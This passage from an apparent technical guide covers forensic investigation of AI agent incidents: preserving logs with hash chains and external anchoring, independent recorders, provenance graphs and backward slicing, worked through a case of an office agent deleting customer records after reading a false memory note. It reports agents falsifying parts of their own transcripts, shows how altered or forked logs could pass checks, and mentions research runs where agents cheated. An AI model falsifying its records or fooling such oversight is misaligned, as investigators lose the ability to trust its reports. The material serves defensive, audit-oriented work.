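The investigator then reconstructs what information the agent had, mostly from its memory files. OpenClaw keeps daily notes and a separate file of lasting memories. It instructs the agent to read the two most recent daily notes at the start of a session, while the harness inserts the lasting memories into the standing instructions. If the office agent ran on OpenClaw and wrote notes regularly, a false note from 3 June would be unlikely to reach the model in September through the daily notes, but it could through the file of lasting memories.

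The investigator next collects the communication between the agent and its users and establishes what each user could see, because with some models OpenClaw forwards only the text marked as final and hides the reasoning and tool calls. The investigator then builds a timeline of the agent's actions. An identifier links each tool result to its call, and scheduled tasks have their own records, which help to identify actions that no user had just requested.

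Finally, the investigator traces each important action back to its origin, which could be a user's message, a memory, a schedule or the agent's earlier reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert would classify an action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. The office agent's deletion seems to derive from an ambiguous instruction. They stress that in this phase the investigator interprets the evidence and adds no new traces. A careless investigator could blame a person for something the parent agent requested, because a sub-agent's transcript labels the parent agent's instructions as messages from a user.

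Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence into five groups:

| Group | Question | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How did the model arrive at its choice? | Reasoning passages in the transcript |
| Identity and configuration | What was the agent, and what could it do? | Settings, their backups, files that define its persona |
| Knowledge and recall | What information had it accumulated? | Memory files, user profile, search index |
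| Communication | Who exchanged information with it, and how? | Messages, attachments, channel settings |
| Actions and effects | What did it do? | Tool calls and results, records of scheduled tasks and sub-agents |

They sorted the findings of two earlier studies into the groups to see whether the groups suited other systems. One study examined ChatGPT's mobile app, and the other examined AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building multi-agent systems. All the findings fitted, but groups this broad would fit most kinds of evidence. The comparison was more useful for exposing gaps in the evidence. The AutoGen study had recovered no written reasoning and no structured record of tool calls, and had found fragments of model responses in memory for only some tasks.

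OpenClaw's disk also lacks important evidence, including the context window that the harness assembles for each model call. A session file sometimes lists the memory and instruction files that the harness inserted, but the list may describe only their latest state. Gruber and Hilgert suggest rebuilding earlier versions of these files from the agent's own read and edit calls, but this would miss any change that a person made directly in a text editor.

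The written reasoning is often incomplete because OpenClaw can save only what the model's provider sends. For several leading models, the provider sends a summary and an encrypted version of the reasoning that investigators cannot read. Gruber and Hilgert still found the summaries from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash comprehensive and informative.

When OpenClaw starts, it also deletes runtime logs that are more than 24 hours old, so restarting the agent two days after an incident could destroy the log of it. These logs help detect tampering, because a tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that somebody altered the transcript. Transcripts last longer than logs, because when a user deletes a conversation, OpenClaw only renames the file and the text remains on the disk.

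Settings like these can change the order in which an investigator should collect evidence. The register of sub-agents is in the seventh layer of the general order, well below host memory and serving logs, but OpenClaw can delete an entry an hour after creating it. An investigator should check the actual deletion times before relying on a general list.

Repeating an incident may not recover the missing evidence. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of periodic duties. The absence of a scheduled task is therefore poor evidence that nobody asked for a reminder. Their catalogue covers only one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and it excludes host memory and network traffic. OpenClaw changes so quickly that some of the file locations it lists may already be out of date.

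### Protecting the evidence from changes

After copying a file, investigators need to be able to show that nobody has altered the copy. They can do this with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a code of 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same code.

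The hash goes into the chain of custody, a record of who copied the file, when, from where, and who has held it since. If the company sends the transcript to the model's provider, the provider can recompute the hash to confirm that it received the same text. The time of copying is especially important for evidence that changes. A copy of the agent's memory from 15:00 does not prove what the memory contained at 10:32, when the agent deleted the customer records.

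These steps protect the evidence only after somebody has collected it. To protect log entries as soon as they are written, the company needs safeguards that operate while the agent runs. The simplest is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or removing old ones. The agent should not have permission to reconfigure this storage. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, points out that if the operator controls the storage, outsiders must still trust the operator.

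A hash chain makes changes detectable by linking each entry to all the entries before it. The hash of event *i* is

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where H is the hash function, *e*ᵢ is the text of the event, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ means that the recorder joins the two before hashing them. The recorder has to write events in a fixed format, since even an extra space would change the result.

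The table applies this to the last three events of the office agent's run. The hashes are invented and four characters long to keep the example readable. The right-hand column contains the values a verifier would compute if an employee later changed the condition in e8 from "archived" to "duplicate".

| Event | Calculation | Original hash | Hash after the change to e8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e8: delete where status=archived | H(*h*₇ ‖ *e*₈) | c07a | 7e33 |
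| e9: the tool reports success | H(*h*₈ ‖ *e*₉) | 91d4 | 04bc |
| e10: the agent reports that the job is done | H(*h*₉ ‖ *e*₁₀) | 2f68 | d915 |

The employee edited only e8, but all three recomputed hashes differ from the stored ones because each hash is an input to the next. The first mismatch is at e8, so the verifier also learns where the alteration starts.

However, an employee who can edit the events may also be able to replace the stored hashes with 7e33, 04bc and d915, which would make the altered log internally consistent. To guard against this, the recorder can send the latest hash, 2f68, to a place the employee does not control, such as an outside timestamping service or a public log. This is called external anchoring. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents with a hash-chained audit log, acknowledges that only such an outside copy can expose a rewrite of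 the whole log.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these safeguards in *Agent Flight Recorder*, using a prototype and a log of 10,000 simulated events. They tampered with the log at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits, but missed the edit to the final event because there was no later entry to check it against. It exposed none of the ten forks, in which a second log branches off from the first with its own valid hashes. With external anchoring, the prototype detected every edit and every fork. The edits were an easy test because they left the later hashes unchanged. A forger who recomputed those hashes would in effect have created a fork, so the fork results better show what anchoring adds.

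Anchoring every event separately would be expensive, so the prototype normally anchors 100 at a time. It hashes each event, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one hash represents the whole batch. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Someone verifying e8 needs its entry and about seven other hashes, but not the text of the other 99 events. That would help the office company keep its customers' details private.

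Batches also leave a period in which tampering can go undetected. At one event per second, a batch of 100 takes 100 seconds to fill, and the office agent's ten events would not fill one. Brömme suggests that high-impact events, such as calls to external tools, may need to be anchored immediately, while routine messages can wait for the next batch. A deletion from a customer database seems a clear case for immediate anchoring.

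Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, for their anchors. They estimated that the anchors would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral third party, and consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Both options need little processing time, since the complete prototype took about 48 millionths of a second to record a typical event.

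A company can keep a permanent chain and still delete personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of each event's content, not the encrypted content itself, so the company can erase customer details when their retention period ends and continue to verify the sequence of decisions. Because investigators cannot read erased text, the company should suspend this deletion as well after an incident.

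### Entries that were false from the start

As Brömme explains, an anchor shows that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time, but a compromised recorder could anchor a harmless substitute for what happened. A faulty harness, or one controlled by an attacker, could also supply false text. Suppose it sent the database a command to delete archived customers but wrote "status=duplicate" in e8. The recorder would hash the false text, add it to the chain and anchor it, and every later check would succeed. Agents can falsify records too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that helped investigate the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated.

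A second recorder can reveal the false entry if it receives its information by a different route. The database's own log would contain the command as it arrived, with the condition "archived". The disagreement alone would not show which log was wrong, but a backup would confirm the database's version by showing that all 40 missing customers had that status. A log that the database copied from the harness would repeat the error. The fidelity score in the Agent Execution Record relies on the same principle.

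In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose a design for multi-agent systems based on independent recording. They start from the premise that in most investigations of agents, "the record is produced by the suspects". They would place a recorder, called a witness, at five points that an agent normally has to pass through to act: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. The witnesses are separate from the agents, take no instructions from the text they record, and keep their signing keys in a protected part of the hardware.

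In the office case, the witness for model calls would hold the context window with both the note and the schema file. The witness for tools would hold the delete command, and the witness for memory would have recorded the false note on 3 June.

Each witness numbers its entries, links them in a hash chain and continuously publishes hashes of its log. The numbers are meant to expose omissions. If the tool witness has entries 211, 212 and 214, an investigator knows that 213 is missing and can ask what happened to it. But a gap appears only if the witness numbered the event. There would be no gap if a corrupt witness never logged the deletion, or if the agent reached the database by a route that no witness monitored.

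Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can defeat a corrupt recorder within a single organisation, so they want the model provider, the tool provider and the company that runs the agent to keep separate witnesses, whose records an investigator can compare. Under their rules for grading findings, an investigator could name a responsible party only with support from independent witnesses in different organisations. Each organisation would publish hashes continuously but disclose the underlying text only under legal process. It could keep the hashes for years after deleting the text, but they would then be useful only for checking copies that somebody else had kept.

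The design also requires the company to publish a signed list before the agent starts work. The list would state which channels the company records and which it knows it does not record. After an incident, a court could use it to distinguish evidence that never existed from evidence that has gone missing. The list would be useful even without the rest of the design, and a company can write one without new technology.

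HANSARD has not been built. Sardianos and colleagues call it "an architecture, not a system", report no tests, and leave open whether companies could afford to record all five points at normal operating speed. The Agent Flight Recorder exists as a prototype, but Bindschaedler and colleagues say it cannot record an action that bypasses it. For now, a company's best second source of evidence is the logs that its databases, operating systems and network equipment already keep, and it needs to copy them before they are due to be deleted.

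## Turning a log into a graph

Once the investigator has a protected copy of the transcript, they can start drawing arrows between the events it records. Each arrow needs a defined meaning, or someone may read "came before" as "caused".

### Three kinds of edge

An order edge means that one event came before another. A data-flow edge means that content passed from one to the other. A causal edge means that somebody changed the first event and showed that the second changed as a result. The office log supports an order edge from the backup check (e7) to the delete call (e8), and a data-flow edge from the delete call to its result (e9), which repeats the call's identifier. It supports no causal edges, because nobody has yet rerun the agent without the old note.

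A graph with only order edges adds nothing to the list of rows. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026), which measures security risks in long agent runs, calls this a sequence graph. The graph joins each event to the next, so the office run's ten events would have nine edges. Order edges are more useful for summarising a long period. Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and Bencomo (2021), in *From a Series of (Un)fortunate Events to Global Explainability*, drew event graphs for flying mobile-phone base stations that learn by trial and error where to hover. Their edges represent temporal and logical relations between events, giving developers an overview of how the system behaves over time.

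*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a failure that order edges cannot reveal. A booking agent reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes before the agent confirms, the run fails even though every step happened in the right order. A successful run would have the same order edges. The investigator needs an edge from the price reading to the confirmation, showing that the confirmation relied on that reading.

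Wang and colleagues leave order edges out of their graphs and keep the order in the timestamps. That seems wise for an investigation, because following order edges backwards from an incident always leads to the first row of the log.

### The W3C PROV model

Data-flow edges have had a standard vocabulary since well before language-model agents existed. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a recommendation of the World Wide Web Consortium, describes how people and processes produced a piece of data or any other thing. It has three main types of node:

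- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a message or a car.
- An **activity** happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Running a database query is an activity.
- A **PROV agent** bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another PROV agent's activity. It can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the user in the office case is a PROV agent as well as the office agent.

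An investigator usually has to split log rows to fit this model. As Wang and colleagues explain, a single row often combines something that happened with the text it used or produced. Row e8 covers both the delete command, which is an entity, and the deletion that the database carried out, which is an activity. The model call that wrote the command is another activity. It has no row of its own, but the full record of e8 identifies it as the run's fifth model call. In a simplified version of PROV's notation, part of the graph would be:

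```
used(model call 5, old note)
used(model call 5, schema file)
used(model call 5, backup result)
wasGeneratedBy(delete command, model call 5)
used(deletion, delete command)
wasInformedBy(deletion, model call 5)
wasGeneratedBy(success report, deletion)
wasAssociatedWith(deletion, office agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(office agent, user)
```

The relation "wasInformedBy" connects two activities when one used an entity that the other generated. Here it links the two activities directly, skipping the delete command between them. PROV's arrows point from the later item to the earlier one, so an investigator can follow them back in time. Many diagrams reverse the arrows to make the sequence of events easier to read.

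The list shows that the fifth model call used the backup result and generated the delete command, but not whether the result affected the command. W3C illustrates the difference with a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The act of painting used the paint and produced the picture, but the picture does not derive from that paint. PROV has a separate relation for derivation, "wasDerivedFrom", which requires some influence as well as a chain of usage and generation. But it does not specify how to establish that influence.

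PROV's definition of usage is more helpful for ruling influences out. An entity cannot have affected an activity before the activity began to use it. If the stored context window showed that the harness had dropped the schema file before the agent wrote its plan, the investigator could conclude that the file had no direct effect on the plan. The file might still have affected the plan indirectly, for example through a summary.

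### Recording model calls with PROV-AGENT

PROV has no specific types for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them for scientific workflows in which agents work alongside ordinary programs. An AIAgent is a kind of PROV agent. An AgentTool is one execution of a tool, and an AIModelInvocation is one call to a model; both are PROV activities. The model call uses a Prompt and an AIModel, which holds details such as the model's name, provider and temperature. The call generates ResponseData, which the graph links to the agent responsible. A tool execution that relies on a model's answer has a "wasInformedBy" edge to the model call.

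The open-source software Flowcept builds this graph while the agent runs. A programmer adds a marker, called a decorator, above the code of each tool, and Flowcept saves the tool's inputs and outputs every time the tool runs. The programmer also sends model calls through a wrapper, which saves the prompt, the response and the model's settings. This way of building a graph is called instrumentation.

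The example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data as the printer adds each layer. A physics model predicts the consequences of different options for the next layers, and another program scores the options. An agent based on GPT-4o then chooses one. Its choice for one layer is an input to its choice for the next, so a mistake can spread through thousands of layers.

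If the agent makes a surprising choice at layer 2, an engineer can trace the decision back through the tool execution to the model call and read the prompt and response. The engineer can also trace it further back, through the scores and the physics model, to the sensor data. Searching forwards from a bad decision shows what it may have affected. That search will return the decision for every later layer, because each depends on the previous one, even if the error had no effect after layer 3.

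Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was not finished, so they ran such queries on a workflow that imitated the printer's. The queries showed that the graph contains the necessary links, but the team did not measure how often people using it found the true source of an error.

### Graphs that a language model extracts

Many logs come from agents without this instrumentation, but a language model can read such a log afterwards and extract a graph from its text. *AgentGraph*, by Wu, Cho and colleagues, describes a platform that does this with six types of node: agent, task, tool, input, output and human.

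In the office case, the user would be a human node and the duplicate removal a task node, with the backup check as a subtask. The request, the note and the schema file would be inputs that the agent consumed. The delete tool would have one edge to the agent that used it and another to the task that required it. The final message would be an output that the task produced and delivered to the user. An "intervenes" relation covers feedback or corrections from a person or another agent, but there were none in this run.

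This graph shows how the agent organised its work, while a PROV-AGENT graph shows what went into and came out of each execution. AgentGraph's schema connects an input to the agent that consumed it, not to a particular model call, so the arrow for the schema file would not show whether the agent read the file before or after it made the plan. AgentGraph's schema also includes a "next" relation between tasks, which is an order edge. Someone who follows every arrow backwards would therefore mix order with data flow.

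AgentGraph first numbers the lines of the log and divides long logs into overlapping windows. A language model extracts a small graph from each window. The software then merges the small graphs, removes duplicates and checks that every node and relation has a permitted type. (The platform can also test altered prompts on a model.)

During extraction, the model may miss a connection between events in different windows, such as a note at the start of a run and a deletion hundreds of steps later. Merging may treat two different files as one because they have the same name. The model may also invent a relation, which a type check will not catch if the relation's type is permitted.

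AgentGraph links every node and edge to the log lines it came from so that users can catch such errors, and a button opens those lines beside the graph. Any extracted graph should have these links, but they do not prove that an edge is correct. If the model drew an arrow labelled "caused" from the backup check to the deletion, the links would lead to rows e7 and e8. Both rows exist, but the label could still be wrong. Wu and colleagues report no figures for how often their extracted nodes and edges are correct.

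Instrumented graphs have different errors. They omit calls to tools that lack the decorator and model calls that bypass the wrapper. They also connect each model call to all of its inputs, even irrelevant ones. But they record what the software handled, so investigators don't have to trust a second model's interpretation of the log.

Graphs often combine edges from both methods, so each edge should be labelled with its origin. Wang and colleagues use "instrumented" for edges the software recorded, "inferred" for edges a person or model added later, and "declared" for edges based on the agent's own account. If the office agent had written that it relied on the schema file, the resulting edge would be declared, the weakest of the three. Zhao has a similar scheme but uses "declared" for reads and writes recorded by additional logging, which are much stronger evidence. Anyone who combines graphs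 from different tools should check which meaning of "declared" applies.

### Relations between pieces of evidence

Wang and colleagues define nine relations. Some of them compare the contents of two items, because knowing where the note and the schema file came from is not enough to show that their contents conflict. The table gives a test for each relation and an example from the office case.

| Relation | Test | Office example |
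|---|---|---|
| Use | Did the harness supply the item to the step? | The fifth model call used the schema file |
| Generate | Did the step produce the item? | The fifth model call generated the delete command |
| Derive | Is the content a transformation of other content? | The plan's condition, if it came from the note |
| Update | Does a new version replace the old one in the same place? | A corrected note that overwrites the false one |
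| Depend-on | Would the step have been different without the item? | Untested: the delete condition may depend on the note |
| Trigger | Would the step have happened at all without it? | Untested: the successful backup check may have triggered the deletion |
| Support | If the item were true, would it be a good reason for the claim or step? | The note supports the reasoning in e5 |
| Contradict | Is it impossible for both items to be true? | The note contradicts the schema file |
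| Invalidate | Does a later item of at least equal authority make the earlier one unusable? | The schema file invalidates the note |

Use and Generate mean the same as in PROV. Support and Contradict have no PROV counterpart, because PROV does not compare contents. Depend-on and Trigger are causal, and a log alone can rarely establish them. The exception is a step the harness starts automatically, such as a retry after an error.

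Support has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. The test assumes the first item is true, so the false note supports the claim that archived rows are duplicates. An investigator who looked only for unsupported claims would miss the problem. To find it, the investigator has to notice that the note contradicts the schema file, and then decide which source has more authority. A database's own schema normally has more authority than an agent's old note about it.

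### Separating what the agent did from what it believed

An agent's log contains both statements and actions, and an agent may state something it never checked. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) puts the two in separate parts of a graph for agents that do research tasks. One part holds acts, such as a check that tests an expectation or a "commit" that carries out the work. The other holds propositions, including beliefs, predictions, and "reliances", which are assumptions the agent builds on without testing them. Edges connect each proposition to the acts that bear on it. Only the result of an executed action can support or refute a proposition, so an agent gets no credit for saying it has verified something.

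In the office run, the claim that archived rows are duplicates would be a reliance, and the delete call would be a commit. The backup check would have no edge to the claim, because it tested whether a backup existed, not what "archived" meant. The graph would therefore show that the agent deleted 40 rows based on an assumption it never tested. An investigator could see this by reading ten log rows, but would have much more trouble in a log of several thousand.

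A language model reads the log five steps at a time and copies a quotation for each act or proposition. Ordinary code discards the item if the quotation does not appear word for word in the step it is attributed to. The model then answers narrow questions about how the items relate. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer is used. Shi and colleagues accept that the code only proves that the quoted text was present. The model could still misclassify a guess as a belief, or connect a check to the wrong claim.

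They scored 119 existing runs from these graphs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores differed by a median of 0.04 when the same model scored a run again, and by 0.08 when another model did. The method is therefore fairly repeatable, but two models can agree on a mistake, so a comparison with outside auditors is more informative. The method flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which auditors had found cheating. It also flagged 13 others, according to the published totals. These are not necessarily errors, because some may reflect the method's broader rules, which also forbid choosing the luckiest of several repeated runs.

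The method depends on how much the agent writes down. If a provider withholds its model's reasoning, the graph has few propositions, and nobody can tell whether the agent had no hypothesis or did not write one down. The extraction is also slow, with a median of 652 model calls per run. This may be acceptable after a serious incident but not for every routine job.

### The backward slice

An investigator can use the graph to find which earlier events could have contributed to the harmful one. The backward slice is the set of all events reachable by following edges backwards from the harmful event. The idea comes from debugging ordinary programs, and Zhao traces it to work in the 1980s. A programmer who finds a wrong value can use a slice to list the instructions that may have affected it.

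The algorithm is short. In this version, arrows point forwards in time, so it looks for edges that end at the current event:

```
function backward_slice(target, edges):
    found = {target}
    to_visit = [target]

    while to_visit is not empty:
        event = remove one item from to_visit
        for each edge (earlier -> event) in edges:
            if earlier is not in found:
                add earlier to found
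                add earlier to to_visit

    return found without target
```

The "found" set prevents the algorithm from visiting an event twice, so the algorithm stops even if the graph contains a loop. It examines each edge at most once and takes almost no time on a graph of ordinary size. The result depends on which edges the investigator supplies.

Two runs of the algorithm, both starting from the delete call, e8, show how much this matters. In the first graph, an edge means that the earlier event was in the context window when the model produced the later one. All seven earlier events were in the context window for the delete call, so the algorithm finds them at once, finds nothing more when it visits them, and returns e1 to e7.

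In the second graph, an edge connects two events that both contain the exact string "status=archived". The string appears in the old note (e2), the plan (e6) and the delete call (e8). This gives edges from e2 to e6, e2 to e8, and e6 to e8. The algorithm returns only e2 and e6.

| Earlier event | In the context-window slice | In the string slice | Relevance to the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
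| e1: user's request | Yes | No | It set the task |
| e2: old note | Yes | Yes | It contains the false definition |
| e3: schema file | Yes | No | It contradicts the note |
| e4: query result | Yes | No | It shows that 40 rows are archived |
| e5: written reasoning | Yes | No | It repeats the false definition in other words |
| e6: plan | Yes | Yes | It contains the condition in the delete call |
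| e7: backup check | Yes | No | It may have encouraged the agent to go ahead |

The string slice uses a simple rule and finds the false note quickly. It misses e5 because the model wrote "the archived rows" instead of copying the condition. It would have missed the plan too if the plan had used different words. String matching can also produce false edges, for example when the number 40 appears in two rows for unrelated reasons.

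The schema file is a different kind of omission. It matters because the agent apparently did not act on it, and a search for what influenced the deletion may miss information that should have influenced it but did not. The investigator can find the file by following the "contradict" edge from the note.

### Complete edges and narrow edges

The context-window slice includes everything relevant but does not narrow the search. Every part of the context window goes into the model's computation, so any part may have affected the output. An investigator cannot remove an edge just because the two texts look unrelated, as the backup check and the delete command do.

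In the extreme case, where every step is assumed to depend on all earlier steps, the graph of a run with *n* events has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 edges, which is 45 for ten events and 4,950 for a hundred. Anyone who knows the number of events can work out the whole graph, so the edges add no information. Zhao calls this assumption "full history" and warns of the same problem. Edges based on a stored context window are somewhat more informative, because the harness may have dropped or compacted earlier events.

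Even well-supported edges can be less informative than they look. Zhao built graphs from six collections of agent runs, using logged access to files, database rows and other resources. In one collection, SWE-Gym, agents try to fix software faults. Zhao first used simple counts, such as the number of steps and tool calls, to predict which of 376 runs had failed. The predictions scored 0.663 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding four summaries of the graph's shape, such as the length of its longest chain, increased the score to 0.804.

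Zhao then made counterfeit graphs in which each step depended on as many earlier steps as in the real graphs, but on different ones. The score with these graphs was 0.811, slightly better than with the real ones. None of the six collections showed a reliable difference between real and counterfeit graphs after correction for multiple tests. The improvement in SWE-Gym is therefore not evidence that the edges pointed to the right events.

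Zhao's result is a good reason to distrust a claim that a graph's overall shape explains a failure. It doesn't show that graphs are useless for investigating a single incident. The test used four summary numbers, two of which could not change when the edges moved, to predict failure across many runs. An investigator would instead follow a particular edge and read the events at both ends.

Several projects use rules between the two extremes. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* connects a tool call to its result, and several tool calls to the message that requested them. It also connects the writing of a stored item to any later reading of it, and a tool result that returns an identifier to any later call that contains it. In the office case, the rule for stored items would connect the old note to run 288, which wrote it in June, if that run's log still existed. The identifier rule would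 not connect the query result to the deletion, because the delete call gave a condition instead of a list of row numbers.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) attaches its edges to the separate arguments of a tool call rather than to the whole call. For a delete call, an investigator could ask where "status=archived" came from, and separately who chose the customer table. The software traces each value backwards and counts how many untrusted sources in a row contributed to it. If it cannot identify a source, it treats the value as hostile. This is sensible when blocking actions, but an investigation should record the source as unknown.

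Detecting paraphrase requires a method that compares meaning. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which analyses a finished run for content that travelled from a source to a later action, and for influence on the agent's choices that leaves no copied content behind. In a test with 400 scenarios, 92.1% of the connections it reported were correct, and it found 93.5% of those that existed. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for an earlier system called FIDES. The researchers built the test themselves because they knew of no existing one, so an independent comparison might be less favourable. For a single incident, a connection that NeuroTaint reports would still be an inferred edge until somebody tested it by changing the source and rerunning the agent.

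### Dependency explosion

Security investigators had a similar problem long before language-model agents. Operating systems can keep audit logs of programs that read or write files and open network connections. *An Automated Attack Investigation Approach Leveraging Threat-Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2025) explains that each log entry has a subject, an action and an object, such as a program that writes a file. Together the entries form a provenance graph. An investigator starts with a security alert and traces the graph backwards to where the attacker got in and forwards to the damage.

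A web browser that runs all week may read thousands of pages and save hundreds of files. The audit log does not show which page led to which file, so a graph built to avoid missing any real link connects each file to everything the browser had read before saving it. If another program opens one of the files, it inherits all those connections. This rapid growth in connections is called dependency explosion. *OCR-APT* (Aly, Mansour and Youssef, 2025) reports that these graphs often have millions of nodes, with only a small subset of them related to an attack.

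Like the browser, a language model takes in many items and produces outputs without recording which items it relied on. Engineers could in principle read the browser's code to find out how it handled a particular page, but a language model's code would show only that the whole context went into the same calculation, and the weights have no labels explaining the result.

Dai and colleagues keep the graph from growing too large by expanding it a little at a time. Their system examines the immediate neighbours of a suspicious node, puts the events in time order and uses a language model to pick out those that look like part of an attack. It then expands the graph only around those events. In 15 attack scenarios with more than 4.3 million log events, its average detection rate was 97.1%, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. In a scenario with malicious code hidden inside a normal program, the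 detection rate was 80.5%.

An investigator could search a long agent run in the same way, starting with the harmful call and expanding only around events that seem relevant. But wrongly dismissing one event can hide the earlier events that led to it. In the office case, somebody who dismissed e2 as a routine memory read would never reach run 288. The investigator should therefore keep the complete context-window graph and return to it if the narrower search finds no convincing explanation.

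## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Even a narrow slice of a long run can contain more events than an investigator has time to read. If the agent has done the same job many times, the investigator can compare the failed run with the others and see where such runs usually fail. If the failure is new, the investigator has to find the mistake within the run itself, by hand or with a language model's help.

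### How software builds a behaviour graph

Bauer and colleagues use behaviour graphs to make this comparison for robots. A robot's log isn't divided into steps, so the software must work out which moments belong together. It passes every moment of every run through the policy's own observation encoder, which produces a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar moments should get similar embeddings. Because the embedding of a single moment is noisy, the software averages the embeddings over a short sliding window.

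The software then uses UMAP to compress each average into fewer numbers, and K-means to assign each window to the nearest of *K* cluster centres. Each cluster is one behaviour. The user chooses *K*, and a larger number gives a more detailed graph. If five windows in a row belong to clusters A, A, A, B and B, the software shortens them to A, B. Every run becomes a short sequence of behaviours that ends in success or failure. Someone has to label these outcomes beforehand.

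Finally, the software merges all the sequences into one graph with a shared start node and two end nodes, success and failure. A model that can interpret images writes a caption for each behaviour from sample frames. The weight of an edge from behaviour *u* to behaviour *v* is the share of all departures from *u* that led to *v*:

*w*(*u* → *v*) = count(*u* → *v*) / Σ count(*u* → *v*′),

where the sum covers every behaviour or outcome *v*′ that ever followed *u*. Each behaviour *c* also has a success likelihood:

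*p*(*c*) = (number of successful runs that visited *c*) / (number of runs that visited *c*).

Suppose a robot drops the carrot in 20 of 60 runs, and 5 of those 20 runs succeed. The success likelihood of dropping the carrot counts each run once, so it is 5/20, or 0.25. The edge weights count every drop. If five of the failed runs include two drops, there are 25 drops in all. The run ends in failure after 15 of them, so the edge to failure has a weight of 15/25, or 0.6. The robot reaches for the carrot again after the other 10, so the edge back to reaching has a weight of 0.4.

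If 36 of the other 40 runs succeeded, the drop would be an obvious place to look, though it might be a symptom of an earlier problem, such as a poor grip several seconds before. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the root cause may lie well before the last behaviour in a failed run. Their software lets the user click on a behaviour or an edge and watch every run that passed through it, starting from that moment.

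The clusters are only approximate, so watching some of these videos is advisable. Bauer and colleagues compared the software's segments with a rough estimate of where each subtask began and ended, based on when the gripper opened and closed. They counted a match only if two segments overlapped by at least 75%. The average F1 score was 0.226 out of 1 with the policy's own embeddings, 0.132 with the robot's joint and gripper readings, and 0.113 with DINOv3, a general-purpose image network. The policy's embeddings did best, but most segments still did not match well. The estimate itself may be part of the problem, since a subtask such as sliding a tray need not involve the gripper opening or closing.

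The graph can also estimate how far a run had progressed at each moment, which might help an investigator see when it stalled. Each behaviour counts for a share of total progress equal to the average share of time successful runs spend on it. Across 43 datasets, the estimates were off by an average of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.155 for a small neural network that used the same embeddings. However, this test covered successful runs and assumed that their progress rose evenly over time, so it does not show how accurately the graph would locate a stall in a failed run.

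### When the route matters

The software finds the most common routes to failure by multiplying the edge weights along each path. This calculation relies on the Markov assumption that the robot's next behaviour depends only on its current one.

The assumption that each step depends only on the one before it can be badly wrong. Suppose the robot moves the ladle aside in 30 of 60 runs and knocks it into the pot in the other 30. It then picks up the corn in all 60, but only the runs where it moved the ladle aside succeed. The graph has one node for picking up the corn, with an edge of weight 0.5 to success and another of weight 0.5 to failure. Multiplying the weights gives the path from moving the ladle aside, through picking up the corn, to failure a likelihood of 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, although no run took that path. The success likelihoods are still correct, because they are calculated from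 complete runs.

Bauer and colleagues offer a prefix tree as an alternative, in which each node stands for the whole path up to that point. Picking up the corn after moving the ladle aside would be one node, with a success likelihood of 1, and picking it up after knocking the ladle into the pot would be another, with a likelihood of 0. The disadvantage is size, since the tree gains branches whenever the robot does things in a new order.

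To keep the tree readable, the software by default hides branches that fewer than 2% of runs followed. With 60 runs, that hides any path that only one run took (1.7%). This default is reasonable for Bauer and colleagues, who want to know which common failures to address with new training data, but somebody investigating a single accident should switch it off.

### Policy graphs and anomaly detection

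Researchers drew graphs of neural policies well before behaviour graphs existed. In these policy graphs, each node is a group of similar states, and the edges show how the agent moves between them. Bauer and colleagues cite two examples for agents that learned by trial and error. Zahavy and colleagues (2016) clustered the internal representations of a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each possible action. Topin and Veloso (2019) grouped states by the features that mattered most. Both studies used low-dimensional policies, which are much simpler than one that controls a robot arm from camera images.

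Graph-based anomaly detection starts with a graph of normal activity and looks for anything that doesn't fit. In a behaviour graph, a transition that almost never occurred in earlier runs would be a simple warning sign. OCR-APT, Aly and colleagues' system for investigating cyberattacks, looks for unusual parts of a computer's provenance graph. This approach can flag harmless behaviour because it is rare and miss harmful behaviour that is routine. If the office agent had relied on its false note every week, deleting archived customers would look normal.

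Some recent methods for language-model agents compare runs without building a graph. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains a model on 103 successful runs of tool-using agents and uses it to find the faulty steps in failed ones. In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) instead compare each new step with a library of past failures. They found that a given system tends to fail in the same few ways. All the failures they examined in SWE-Agent, which repairs software, were incorrect code, edits that went wrong, or changes in the wrong place.

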